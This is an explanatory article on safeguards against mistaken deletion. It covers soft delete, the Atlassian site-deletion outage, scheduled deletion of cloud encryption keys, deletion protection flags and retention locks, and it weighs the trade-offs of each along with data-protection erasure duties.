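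Opponents responded with their own proposal to put Timelock under the control of a small group. The two sides then compromised and agreed to cancel both proposals. The delay helped by giving them time to negotiate, but the outcome depended on the proposer's willingness to make a deal. The attacker in the Beanstalk case would have had little reason to agree to one.

Afterwards, a member proposed giving someone the power to cancel malicious proposals that had passed but not yet taken effect. This makes the delay more useful, but it concentrates power in a system meant to spread it among token holders. Whoever holds the veto can also block an honest change, including an urgent repair.

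## Trash folders and soft delete

A trash folder is a form of soft delete in which only the permanent deletion is delayed. Google Drive and Gmail give users 30 days to recover deleted items, according to *Soft Delete* (tautik.bearblog.dev). The software company Atlassian announced a 14-day recovery window for customer sites after one of its scripts permanently deleted hundreds of them (Atlassian, 2022).

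When someone puts a file in the trash on a desktop computer, the system moves it to a special folder and records where it came from. Restoring the file moves it back, and emptying the trash permanently deletes the file.

To soft-delete a database record, a program leaves its row in the table and writes the current time into an extra column, often called `deleted_at`. Ordinary queries then select only rows where that column is empty. To restore the record, the program clears the column. A purge job, which might run every night, permanently removes rows that have been soft-deleted for longer than the retention period.

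Suppose a shop has three customers in its database and a retention period of 30 days. On 1 March an employee deletes Bell and Cole. Bell phones on 10 March to ask what happened to her account, and the employee restores it. Nobody asks about Cole, so the purge job removes that row on 31 March. The `deleted_at` column changes as follows:

| Customer | 1 March | 10 March | 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
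| Avery | empty | empty | empty |
| Bell | 1 March | empty | empty |
| Cole | 1 March | 1 March | row removed |

On 2 March the shop's website shows only Avery, although the table still contains all three rows. The purge on 31 March finalises Cole's deletion, and after that only a backup could bring the row back.

The purge job depends on the recorded time. *What Are Soft Deletes, and How Are They Implemented?* demonstrates the method with a simpler column that contains only yes or no, which is enough to hide a row. But a purge job could not use it to determine whether Cole's row was deleted a month ago or an hour ago. Recording who or what deleted each row is useful too. If a faulty script deletes a thousand customers on a day when employees also delete ten on purpose, someone has to tell the two groups apart before restoring anything.

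### Forgotten filters

A query that leaves out the condition on `deleted_at` treats deleted rows as live ones. Some software libraries add the condition automatically, but not when an engineer writes a query by hand or another program reads the same database. Hall writes in *The hard truth about soft deletion* that when a project has a rule everybody must always remember, she has never seen everybody remember it.

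*The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* is an engineer's account of an accident at a company that sold event tickets. A buyer could claim a seat for five minutes during checkout, after which a background program deleted the claim and released the seat. The company soft-deleted these claims, and a library called Paranoia hid them from later queries. While moving deleted claims to a separate collection, the engineer removed the library before the move was complete. The background program's queries then returned old claims again, and it released seats that people had already paid for. The company sold the same seats at a Shawn Mendes concert several times and had to refund hundreds of double bookings.

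The engineer concludes that nobody should use soft deletes in serious systems, but contributes to a product that offers an alternative. The engineer also concedes that automated tests should have caught the error and that the change should have been released in several steps. The accident happened while the company was removing soft delete, and the engineer had forgotten that the library was filtering anything, so it is good evidence that removing a hidden filter is dangerous.

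The database can apply the filter through a view, a stored query that programs can use like a table. If every program reads from a view of the live rows, programmers don't have to remember to add the filter. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* combines views with database rules to do this. *Modeling discussions*, a post about the database RavenDB, objects to having a database silently turn a delete command into something else, because engineers then lose track of what the system is doing. It recommends that the database reject commands to delete records such as invoices. Businesses cancel invoices rather than delete them, and a cancellation has its own tax consequences.

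### Names and dependent records

Suppose Cole tries to open a new account on 15 March with the same email address. If the database requires every address to be unique, it rejects the new account because the old row still contains that address. This may puzzle the shop's staff, who can't see a customer with that address.

Craft CMS's *Soft Deletes*, documentation for a website-building program, tells developers not to enforce uniqueness on these tables except for each row's ID. The database then also allows two live customers to have the same address. Hall describes the more precise solution of requiring uniqueness only among live rows. Cole can then open the new account, but restoring the old one would cause a conflict. Keeping a deleted item's name reserved is inconvenient, but it guarantees that the item can have its old name back when restored.

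Soft delete can cause trouble with dependent records. The shop's orders refer to its customers, and with ordinary deletion the database can either refuse to delete a customer who has orders or delete the orders too, which is called a cascade. A soft delete only changes a column, so the database does neither. Cole's orders stay live but belong to a customer nobody can see.

A library may run the cascade itself, with the opposite result. Hall warns that if programmers set up soft delete for customers but forget to do so for orders, deleting a customer permanently deletes the orders. Bell would get her account back on 10 March without her orders.

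A cascade can also start from an action that doesn't look like a deletion. In *How We Lost 54k GitHub Stars*, Roztočil describes how he briefly made the public repository of his program HTTPie private by mistake. GitHub permanently deleted the project's stars and watchers, the lists of users who had bookmarked or followed it over ten years, and making the repository public again did not bring them back. Roztočil knew about this rule, but he thought he was in a different, empty repository, and GitHub's confirmation box looked the same for both. The HTTPie team concluded that databases should use soft deletes and delay permanent deletion.

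### Commands that bypass the trash

A trash folder protects only files that are moved to it. `rm`, the standard delete command in a Unix shell, bypasses the trash and removes files immediately, and AI agents often work through a shell.

Automatic clean-up programs bypass the trash too. In December 2021 a script permanently deleted 77 terabytes of research data from a Japanese university's supercomputer, according to The Stack. The script contained a command to delete log files more than ten days old, and an update by the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, made it delete the wrong files. The command was in effect a purge job with a ten-day retention period. Every soft-delete system needs a similar program to erase data without confirmation, and there is no grace period for undoing that program's mistakes.

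Backups are the usual remedy for a mistaken deletion, but some services store a resource's backups as part of the resource, so deleting the resource also deletes its backups. A deletion can also remove other things people need for recovery, as happened at Atlassian.

### The Atlassian outage of April 2022

Atlassian sells Jira, Confluence and other programs that organisations use to plan projects and share documents. Each customer has at least one site, which contains its programs, data and user accounts. In 2021 Atlassian built a separate app, Insight – Asset Management, into one of its main products and then wanted to remove the old app from customers' sites. Atlassian (2022) described what went wrong in a public review.

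The team that requested the removal gave another team a list of IDs, which the second team ran through an existing script. The list should have contained app IDs, but it contained the IDs of entire sites. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and gave no warning about whether it was deleting an app or a site.

Atlassian had reviewed and tested the script. The reviewers checked how it called the deletion interface but not what the IDs referred to. Testing could not reveal the error because the IDs did not exist in the test environment. A first run on 30 real sites succeeded because staff had collected the correct IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding.

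The next run, from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. The script deleted the sites one at a time, so if its pace was steady, about two-thirds of them still existed when the first customer complaint arrived at 07:46. Atlassian's monitoring had raised no alarm, because the script was using a standard deletion procedure. Engineers did not connect the complaint with the script until 08:53.

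During the outage, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, wrote that the script could either mark items for deletion or delete them permanently. TechRadar quotes him as saying that Atlassian used the first mode in normal operations so that it could recover the data, and needed the second for "compliance reasons". The engineers used the wrong mode as well as the wrong IDs, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*.

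Atlassian's later review focuses on the IDs and the missing warning and does not mention the two modes. The choice of mode seems at least as important, because in the normal mode the wrong IDs would still have taken 883 sites offline, but engineers could presumably have restored them by removing the deletion marks.

Instead they had to restore the sites from backups, which Atlassian keeps for 30 days. They lost very little data, since they could restore most customers' sites to their state five minutes before the deletion. But this took up to 14 days. Each of Atlassian's data stores holds data from many customers, most of whom still had working sites, so engineers could not return a whole store to an earlier state. They had to extract the data of each deleted site. They had done this for single sites but had no automated way to do it for hundreds.

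At first the engineers created a new site to replace each deleted one. Each new site had a new ID, so they had to change the many customer records that still contained the old one, including those of apps made by other companies. This method had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours for a batch of sites. Restoring everyone this way would have taken three weeks, so on 9 April the engineers proposed recreating the deleted records under their old IDs. The change removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours per site. They restored 112 sites by the first method and 771 by the second. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April.

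The script had also deleted the sites' web addresses and the contact details of their administrators. The normal support form required a valid site address, so customers could not use it, and Atlassian did not know how to reach many of them. A soft delete could fail in the same way if the system sent the deletion notice to an address it had just hidden along with the site.

Atlassian promised to make soft deletes universal and to prevent customer data from being deleted unless it had first been soft-deleted. It would test restoring the data before each deletion and try every new kind of deletion on its own sites first. It also promised to store backup copies of customers' contact details outside its products. By August, Atlassian had reduced the number of systems that could delete sites.

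The 14-day window, announced in November, begins when the site is suspended and users lose access. Administrators see a notice in their control panel and can ask Atlassian to restore the site until the 14 days are over. In April, such a window would have given Atlassian two weeks to act on the complaint that arrived at 07:46, with the sites' data and IDs intact. It would not have prevented the outage, since customers would still have been locked out.

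### The case against soft delete

Many engineers think soft delete isn't worth the trouble. Leach, in *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* (2022), argued that it adds complexity and risk to all other queries in the database and makes purging hard. The database won't remove a row while other rows refer to it, so the purge job has to remove all the connected rows at the same time. Leach once wrote a purge query that covered 30 tables. If a programmer later adds another table and forgets to include it, the query may work until the first rows in that table reach the end of their retention period, perhaps a year later, and then fail.

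Leach also doubted that anyone restored soft-deleted records. He had worked at the hosting company Heroku and the payments company Stripe, which both used soft delete, and in more than ten years he had not known anyone to do it. A former colleague later told him that Stripe had occasionally done it for customers in serious trouble.

He explained that deletion usually has effects outside the database, such as shutting down a server, which clearing `deleted_at` does not reverse. At Heroku, important customers sometimes deleted an app by accident. The engineers could in theory have restored it, but nobody had ever tried, and they did not want to try for the first time during an emergency. Instead, they created a new app and helped the customer copy the settings and data from the deleted one.

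Leach presents this as a case in which soft delete went unused, but the engineers could copy the customer's data only because Heroku had kept it. The case is better evidence against relying on an untested restore than against keeping deleted data. Atlassian's promise to test each restoration beforehand addresses that problem.

Alex B reports a similar experience in *The challenges of soft delete*. His team had special code for restoring records, which was always an incomplete and faulty copy of the code for creating them. They eventually removed it and restored records by creating them again with the normal code. Old data then had to pass the current rules, so nobody could restore a record that had become invalid in the meantime.

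The rarity of restores is a weak argument against soft delete by itself, because one restore may save a customer's entire site. Leach's experience also comes mostly from records that an engineer would have had to restore by hand, whereas users can restore items from a trash folder themselves. Atlassian says it regularly restores data that customers have deleted by accident, though it does so from backups. Hall suggests that reliable backups, or a clearer interface that prevents accidental deletions, may be enough for some systems.

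On the programmers' forum Hacker News, defenders of soft delete replied to Alex B's essay. One who works in banking prefers it because every programmer can see from the `deleted_at` column that the table contains deleted rows, and because reports on past and present customers can use the same data. He added that deletions are easy to undo when all the relationships are still in place, although he hadn't needed to do so often. Another participant pointed out that soft delete preserves only what people delete. If an employee overwrites Bell's address with a wrong one, the old address is lost unless the system also records changes.

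### A separate table for deleted records

Leach instead proposed copying the row into a separate table for deleted records before removing it from its original table. Ordinary queries then need no filter to exclude deleted data, and the database can again check that orders belong to existing customers. A single command can purge everything older than the retention period. Leach reported no problems after several months of using this design.

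A trigger can do the copying automatically. It is a small program that the database runs when a particular event occurs, such as the deletion of a row. Alex B would choose triggers for a new project. They also work during a cascade, so deleting Cole would copy Cole's orders too, and each copy can include a note that the orders were deleted because the customer was. But restoring from these copies is harder than emptying a column, because someone has to turn them back into rows in the right tables.

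The two designs are equivalent as grace periods, since both hide the record immediately and erase it later, but they fail differently. If a programmer forgets the filter, the shop sees deleted customers. Forgetting to attach the trigger to a new table makes deletions from that table permanent, and nobody may notice until they need a record back. Alex B's former team had a similar problem and lost some records because it relied on its application, rather than a trigger, to save deleted records, and the application had bugs. One participant in the Hacker News discussion distrusts triggers because, in his experience, nobody takes responsibility for them and they fill up with slow code.

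Moving deleted records to a separate table seems better where people mainly want a safety net, and marking them as deleted in a column seems better where users often delete and restore things themselves. There is little evidence for either choice, because engineers on both sides argue from their own projects and nobody has systematically compared how many records each design saved and how many faults it caused.

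### The cost of keeping deleted data

Deleted data takes up space until the purge, so a 30-day retention period requires roughly enough storage to hold what the system deletes in 30 days. This storage is usually cheap, but it becomes expensive when nobody sets a retention period. Alex B suspects that a large share of projects have neither a retention period nor a purge job. He saw one system in which a tool for managing cloud resources deleted and recreated the same records every time it ran, eventually leaving millions of soft-deleted rows.

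Soft-deleted rows also slow down other work. A participant in the Hacker News discussion had seen tables in which 50% to 70% of the rows were soft-deleted, which noticeably reduced speed. Others replied that better indexes would solve this, since the database would have to handle just as many rows if the business doubled its customers. Restoring a backup of the whole database also takes longer if much of the data is soft-deleted, and engineers usually have to do this when delays are especially harmful. Engineers who change a table's structure must also make sure the change works for deleted rows from years ago.

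### Duties to erase

Some people want their data deleted immediately. A request on Atlassian's issue tracker, *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, includes a complaint that when a customer cancels and deletes a site, Atlassian may just suspend it.

Data-protection law can turn such a wish into a duty. In the UK and the EU, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, says the organisation must act without undue delay and respond within one month, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. Soft-deleting the person's row does not meet this duty, because the organisation still has the data. This is presumably why Atlassian's script had a permanent mode, which bypassed the window and which engineers then used by mistake.

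The duty also covers backups, but the ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to remove one person's data from a backup immediately. The data may remain there until a newer backup overwrites it on a fixed schedule, if the organisation puts it "beyond use" in the meantime and tells the person what will happen to it. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, the ICO's conditions for "beyond use" are that the organisation must not use the data for any decision about the person, must not give other organisations access to it, must keep it secure, and must commit to erasing it permanently once that becomes possible.

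A soft-deleted row meets these conditions less well than a backup does. The shop keeps Cole's row in its live database so that an employee can restore it and use it again, which is close to the opposite of putting it beyond use. An ordinary 30-day trash folder therefore seems a poor way to handle an erasure request, even though the ICO allows about 30 days for a response. The organisation can instead use that time for checks before it erases anything. The ICO allows it to ask for proof of identity if it doubts who is making the request, which guards against someone having another person's account erased.

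EU regulators have not settled how quickly organisations must delete data from backups. In 2025, 32 national authorities, coordinated by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), investigated the right to erasure and received answers from 764 organisations. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that half of the responding authorities had concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasure requests in backups and waited for the backups to expire, after periods that varied widely. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

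Soft-delete and backup retention periods can also add up. Atlassian purges a site 14 days after a customer deletes it and keeps backups for 30 days, so the last backup containing the site could expire about 44 days after the deletion.

One organisation in the EDPB's investigation used a form of soft delete that takes more account of privacy. When a person's data reaches the end of its retention period, a tool moves it from all of the organisation's systems to a separate one that employees cannot use. That system permanently erases the data a month later. If the tool removes data by mistake, somebody could still retrieve it during that month, but ordinary staff can't look it up. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution and lists a similar arrangement among its best practices. It describes the solution as a way of ending a retention period, so it does not establish that an organisation may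 always wait a month after someone asks for erasure.

Restoring a backup can also undo an erasure. If Cole asks the shop to erase his data in April and the shop's database fails in May, restoring a backup from March will bring his data back. The French regulator CNIL requires organisations to prevent this, according to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*. The EDPB expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to the restored system. The shop therefore has to keep enough information about Cole to recognise his records in an old backup.

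## Scheduled deletion of encryption keys

Atlassian could rebuild its deleted sites from backups, but backups don't help someone who has deleted an encryption key. Encryption uses a key, a long random number, to turn data into ciphertext, which can't be read without the key. A backup of encrypted data is a copy of the ciphertext, so reading it takes the same key. Deleting the key therefore makes the original and all its copies unreadable at once, and there are far too many possible keys to find the right one by guessing.

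Many organisations keep their encryption keys in a cloud provider's service, such as AWS Key Management Service (KMS). A key may protect one file or a company's entire archive. AWS says that KMS neither stores the ciphertexts nor records how many there are, so someone about to delete a key can't look up how much data will become unreadable.

Some people destroy keys to get rid of the data, which is called crypto-shredding. It could be used to erase one person's data from backups. If the shop had encrypted Cole's records under a key used for nothing else, destroying that key would make them unreadable in every backup, without anyone having to open the backups.

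### Deleting a key in AWS

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) lets the person or program ordering a key's deletion choose a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30 days, according to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* reference page. The actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer, and KMS shows the exact deletion time. Until then, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. Afterwards, KMS permanently deletes the key and its associated records. According to the security company Trend Micro, cancelling leaves the key disabled, so someone has to enable it before programs can use it.

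KMS writes one entry in the account's activity log when someone schedules a key's deletion and another when it deletes the key. Only the first comes in time to save the key, and it helps only if somebody reads the log during the window or has set up a program to watch it.

Usually only a key's administrators can schedule or cancel its deletion. But AWS's *Control access to key deletion* notes that anyone with full administrator access to the account or full access to KMS may already be able to do both. Users can also schedule several keys for deletion at once in the control panel, so one careless selection can affect many systems.

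Keeping a separate copy of a deleted key may not be enough to recover the data. Customers can generate the key material, the secret number itself, and import it into KMS. But symmetric keys use the same secret to encrypt and decrypt, and with these keys KMS ties every ciphertext to details unique to one KMS key. If a customer deletes that key and imports the same number into a new one, the new key can't decrypt the old data.

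### The window as a test

A key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. KMS keeps the key but rejects every request to encrypt or decrypt with it, so a program that needs the key fails while there is still time to cancel the deletion. As with a soft-deleted file, the waiting period gives people a chance to reconsider and to find out whether anything still depends on the key.

Scheduling a key for deletion can cause an outage, and cancelling the deletion does not always repair all the damage. According to AWS, a database in Amazon's RDS service that loses access to its key can be recovered for only seven days. Some databases with replicas skip this recoverable stage. If someone schedules a key for deletion in 30 days, cancelling on day 20 will restore the key but not the database. The owner would presumably have to restore a backup, which is readable again now that the key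 works.

A failed request can go unnoticed, for example when it comes from a script that runs at night. AWS explains how to set up an alarm that sends an email when a program tries to use a key that is pending deletion. The customer has to create a lasting activity log, send it to AWS's monitoring service, and add a filter that counts the relevant errors. The recipient also has to confirm the email subscription. A single failed request triggers the alarm, but the email doesn't name the key or the operation, so the recipient has to find those in the log. AWS suggests cancelling the deletion at that point to allow more time to investigate.

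### Systems that keep running without the key

Many AWS services use a KMS key only to unlock a second key, called a data key, which encrypts the data itself. A program that has already unlocked its data key can keep working after the KMS key becomes unusable.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a server:

1. When the customer creates the disk, KMS generates a data key for it. AWS stores an encrypted copy of the data key with the disk.
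2. When the customer attaches the disk to a server, AWS uses the KMS key to decrypt the data key and keeps the result in the server's hardware.
3. Someone makes the KMS key unusable. The server continues to read and write as before, because it needs only the data key.
4. The customer detaches the disk, and AWS removes the unlocked data key from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the disk fails.

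If step 4 happens during the window, the customer can cancel the deletion and reattach the disk, but if it happens afterwards, the data is lost. A disk may stay attached for months or years without any request to KMS, according to AWS, so a 30-day window can easily pass without an error or an alarm. Someone who discovers the problem after the key is gone could presumably still copy the data elsewhere if nobody has detached the disk or restarted the server.

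Checking past use has the same weakness. In most regions, KMS has recorded the last use of each key since 23 April 2026 and shows the date to anyone about to schedule a deletion. But a key that protects a busy server's disk may appear unused for months. AWS therefore tells customers to check that no disks or disk snapshots depend on a key before deleting it, however long ago it was last used.

The test also misses some uses of asymmetric keys, which come in pairs. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. KMS lets customers download the public key and share it, and people who have it can go on encrypting messages after someone schedules the pair for deletion, and even after the deletion itself. They receive no warning, and the alarm can't detect encryption done outside KMS. An attempt to decrypt one of these messages during the window would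 fail and trigger the alarm, but a recipient who first tries after the window closes won't be able to recover the message.

### The chance of catching an occasional job

Some programs use a key only occasionally, such as for a monthly report or an annual audit. Suppose a job uses the key every T days, and someone schedules the key's deletion at a time unrelated to the job's timetable. The next run is equally likely to come at any point in the following T days, so the chance that it falls within a window of W days is W/T, or 1 if W is at least T.

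A monthly job has a 7/30 chance, or about 23%, of running during a seven-day window. The table gives the chances for several windows, counting a month as 30 days and a quarter as 90.

| Job runs | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window | 120-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarterly | 8% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Yearly | 2% | 8% | 25% | 33% |

AWS's longest window would therefore miss a quarterly job two times out of three, and a yearly job eleven times out of twelve.

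These figures are optimistic in some respects. They assume that the job has to request the key from KMS, and that someone notices the failure and cancels the deletion in time. They also assume that the deletion is scheduled at a random time, but people often clean up just after finishing a task. If an engineer schedules old keys for deletion the day after an annual audit, a 30-day window will end long before the next audit could reveal the mistake.

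A key with many users is safer to delete, because one failure is enough to show that somebody still needs it. If ten yearly jobs run at unrelated times, the chance that at least one falls in a 30-day window is about 58%. The most dangerous key to delete is one with a single, rare use, such as opening an archive that a company needs only after a disaster or when a court asks for it. These events follow no schedule, so no window is certain to include one.

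### Disabling a key first

An administrator can also disable a key without scheduling its deletion. Requests to use the key fail in the same way, but the administrator can enable it again at any time, so the test can last as long as necessary. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* advises customers whose key serves a quarterly process to keep it disabled until that process has completed successfully. Both Google and AWS recommend disabling a key before deleting it and watching the logs for failed attempts to use it.

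If everyone forgets about a disabled key, the data is also still recoverable years later, whereas a forgotten scheduled deletion makes the data unrecoverable within about a month. But the customer keeps paying for a disabled key that may be useless, and the key counts towards the account's limit.

Disabling a key also doesn't reveal that an attached disk depends on it, because the server still has the disk's data key. An engineer could expose the dependence by restarting the server or reattaching the disk while the key is disabled, when a failure would be easy to repair.

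The waiting period is useful even after a key has been disabled for a long trial, because someone may then schedule the wrong key for deletion. The trial didn't cover that key, so the waiting period is the first test of whether anything needs it.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud KMS and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault also make a key unusable immediately and destroy it later. They differ from AWS in how long the waiting period lasts and who sets it.

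| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest window | 7 days | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Default | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Longest window | 30 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| When someone chooses it | At each deletion | When creating the key | When creating the vault |

Google Cloud creates a new version of a key each time its secret is replaced, so a key can have several versions. Customers destroy individual versions, which affects only the data encrypted under them. Google Cloud's *Key version states* explains that nobody can change a key's deletion window after creating the key, and that a restored version comes back disabled.

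Google Cloud KMS used to wait 24 hours by default before destroying a key, so a monthly job that needed the key had about a 3% chance of running before it was destroyed. According to the *Cloud KMS release notes*, keys created since 1 February 2024 get 30 days unless the customer chooses otherwise. Older keys presumably still have the short window, since it is fixed when the key is created. Comments in Google's sample code still give the default as 24 hours, so developers who copy the code may misjudge how long they have to cancel the deletion.

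Azure keeps keys in containers called vaults, and all the keys in a vault share one recovery window. Microsoft says the 90-day default gives users enough time to notice an accidental deletion. However, a user with a special permission can purge a deleted key immediately unless the vault has purge protection, which is off by default. Customers can also delete a whole vault, but after recovering it they have to recreate its access assignments and its subscriptions to event notices.

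None of these three services has a waiting period long enough to be sure of catching a job that uses the key once a year. The Chinese provider Huawei Cloud does, and its *Why Cannot I Delete a CMK Immediately?* gives a range of 7 days to 1,096 days (about three years).

### Who chooses the window

AWS waits 30 days by default before deleting a key, but the caller can change the waiting period for each deletion. Someone in a hurry can shorten it to seven days. A script can also do this, and the person running it may never see the setting.

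An administrator can restrict the choice of waiting period with a rule in the account's access policies. An example rule from AWS rejects any request to schedule a deletion with a waiting period of 21 days or less, so callers must choose 22 to 30 days. Changing the 21 to 29 would leave 30 days as the only option.

AWS's sample policy for key administrators lets them both schedule a key's deletion and replace the key's policy. If the minimum waiting period is set in the key's policy, an administrator can remove it and then choose seven days. The rule gives better protection in a policy that key administrators can't edit.

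Another AWS rule can block the deletion or disabling of recently used keys. An example in AWS's blog post on last-use records blocks both for 365 days after a key's last use. If a key has no recorded use, KMS counts from the key's creation or from the day KMS began keeping records, whichever is later. In most regions, the example would therefore block the deletion or disabling of every key it covers until late April 2027. After that, it would still allow someone to delete a key that protects a disk that has been attached for more than a year.

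Google lets an organisation set a minimum window for all its new keys. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* lists minimums of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. An organisation can also require that a key version be disabled before anyone schedules its destruction. This would stop someone who selects a version in use by mistake, because that version is still enabled. The requirement doesn't specify how long the version must stay disabled, so one person with both permissions could disable it and schedule its destruction a minute later. Google suggests giving the two permissions to different people.

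### When a key has to be destroyed quickly

Because of the same delay, an organisation that uses crypto-shredding to answer an erasure request can't complete the erasure in AWS for at least seven days. With the default window, a deletion scheduled on the day of the request would finish at about the end of the month that the ICO allows for a response. Nobody can use the key in the meantime, which seems closer to putting the data "beyond use" than hiding a database row is. But the data isn't erased yet, because an administrator can still cancel the deletion.

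Deletion can take longer than a single waiting period. AWS lets customers keep linked copies of a key in several regions, and the waiting period for the primary key starts only after KMS has deleted the last copy. Each wait lasts at least seven days, so deleting the whole set takes at least 14. In Google Cloud, the key material may remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the waiting period ends, although the customer can no longer recover it. With the default 30-day waiting period, full deletion can therefore take up to 75 days from the request.

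The wait does little harm if the aim is only to stop programs from using the key, because the key becomes unusable as soon as its deletion is scheduled. It is more dangerous if an intruder has taken over an administrator's account and could cancel the deletion, enable the key and read the data.

Customers who import their own key material into AWS can avoid the wait. AWS's *DeleteImportedKeyMaterial* says they can delete the material from KMS at any time, which makes the key unusable. They can undo this by importing the same material into the same KMS key, so the deletion is permanent only if they no longer have a copy. Google similarly allows a waiting period of zero for keys that accept only imported material. Both providers can do without a waiting period because the customer is supposed to have a copy.

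Organisations that expect to need to destroy Google Cloud keys quickly have to plan for it when they create them. Google recommends longer minimum windows for production data and shorter ones for test systems or for timely crypto-shredding. But its organisation-wide rule sets only a minimum, so someone can still create a key with a 120-day window even if the organisation may later want to destroy that key in a day.

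## Deletion protection flags and retention locks

A deletion protection flag is a setting on a resource such as a database or a server. While it is on, requests to delete the resource fail, and the caller has to switch it off with a separate request first. Unlike a waiting period, the flag doesn't depend on somebody noticing a mistaken deletion in time.

Unlike a grace period, which delays deletion, a deletion protection flag adds a step. When the flag blocks a deletion, nothing is left pending, so the resource stays unless someone switches the flag off and deletes it again. Once the flag is off, deletion happens as quickly as if the flag had never existed.

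### Flags on databases and servers

Amazon's database service, RDS, has had a deletion protection flag since 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the flag applies in the control panel, on the command line and in the API, so a script cannot avoid it by switching between them. Turning it off means changing one of the database's settings, which AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says causes no outage. People using the database therefore have no way of noticing the change.

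The flag is on by default only for databases created in the control panel. A program that creates a database has to enable it explicitly. In Aurora, an AWS database system that runs several servers as a cluster, the flag applies to the cluster as a whole, and AWS's *deletionProtection* warns that callers can still delete individual servers in a protected cluster.

The equivalent for AWS's rented virtual machines is termination protection, which is off by default. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* lists several ways in which a protected machine can still disappear:

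- Someone shuts it down from inside, and its settings tell AWS to delete it on shutdown.
- AWS has scheduled the machine for termination.
- Auto Scaling, which adds and removes machines as demand changes, removes it because it is unhealthy or no longer needed.

Customers can't protect Spot Instances, the discounted machines that AWS may take back, at all.

A request that fails because of deletion protection may also still delete some machines. In an AWS example, one request tries to delete four machines, two in each of two zones, and one of the four is protected. AWS reports that the request failed and keeps both machines in the protected machine's zone, but deletes the two in the other zone.

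Google's database service, Cloud SQL, has a similar flag. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*, the flag doesn't stop anyone from deleting the database's backups or the whole project that contains the database. Google can also suspend and then delete a protected database over unpaid bills. A clone of a protected database inherits the flag, but a read replica, a copy that serves queries, does not.

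These flags protect the resource as a whole but not its contents. A program that can log in to a protected database can still empty every table in it.

### Terraform's prevent_destroy

Many teams manage cloud resources with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that creates, changes and deletes resources to match a configuration file. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a second file, the state. The command `terraform plan` shows what would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state. Normally, `terraform destroy` first prints "There is no undo" and waits for someone to type "yes", but users can turn this prompt off.

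An engineer can add a rule called `prevent_destroy` to a resource's description, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete the resource. But Terraform doesn't copy the rule into the state. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that if someone removes the description from the configuration, the rule goes with it and Terraform deletes the real resource. The rule therefore doesn't protect a resource when an engineer removes its description by mistake.

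The rule also applies only to Terraform, so someone using another tool can still delete the resource. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups* distinguishes two similarly named settings that protect a database from deletion. One stops Terraform from deleting it, and Google's platform enforces the other.

HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly. Terraform can make some changes only by deleting a resource and creating a new one, and the setting blocks those changes too. If engineers have to switch it off for ordinary maintenance, they will probably get used to doing so.

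### Who can switch the flag off

If the same credential can switch off the flag and delete the resource, deletion takes two requests instead of one, which is enough to stop many slips. Atlassian's script, for example, would have failed at the first site if the sites had had such a flag and the script had not been written to switch it off. But the flag does not stop a caller who is determined to delete the resource, such as an intruder or an honest engineer who is sure that the production database is a test copy.

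The security company Elastic publishes a rule, *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, that searches the AWS activity log for successful changes that set the flag to false. The rule warns people but gives them no time to act, because the caller can send the deletion request a moment later. A compulsory wait between the two requests would give them time, but AWS and Google describe no such wait for their flags.

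The alternative is to let one person or program switch off the flag and a different one delete the database. In Cloud SQL, changing the flag takes permission to update the database, which the Editor role includes. Google Cloud's *Delete instances* says that by default only the Admin and Owner roles can delete one. An editor can therefore switch off the flag but not delete the database. An administrator can presumably do both, so the default roles don't require two people for a deletion. A customer can separate the permissions with custom roles, giving one account permission to delete but not update, and another the reverse. Whoever assigns the permissions could still take both.

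Some permissions are hard to separate. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion*, the same permission lets a user create virtual machines and reset their deletion protection flag. A program that creates servers and later deletes them would therefore normally be able to remove their protection.

The second party can also be outside the organisation. AWS Managed Services operates cloud systems for customers, and AWS's *RDS Database Stack* lists a change to the deletion flag as a request that requires AWS's approval and should take about 60 minutes. This adds a delay as well as a step, but the approval is useful only if the approver checks which database the request is for.

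### Locks that nobody can lift

A retention lock prevents permanent deletion until a set date. Amazon's file storage service, S3, has one called Object Lock. In its compliance mode, even the root user, who has full control of the account, cannot delete a locked file or shorten its retention period. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the only way to delete the file early is to delete the entire AWS account.

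Object Lock also has a governance mode, which users with a special permission can override. Their request must include an explicit instruction to bypass the lock, an extra step much like switching off a flag. The S3 control panel includes that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can click "Delete" there and succeed without the extra step.

Even in compliance mode, a file can be hidden from ordinary requests. S3 stores successive versions of a file, and the lock protects a particular version. If a caller asks to delete the file without naming a version, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker that hides the file. This is a soft delete, and someone can make the locked version visible again.

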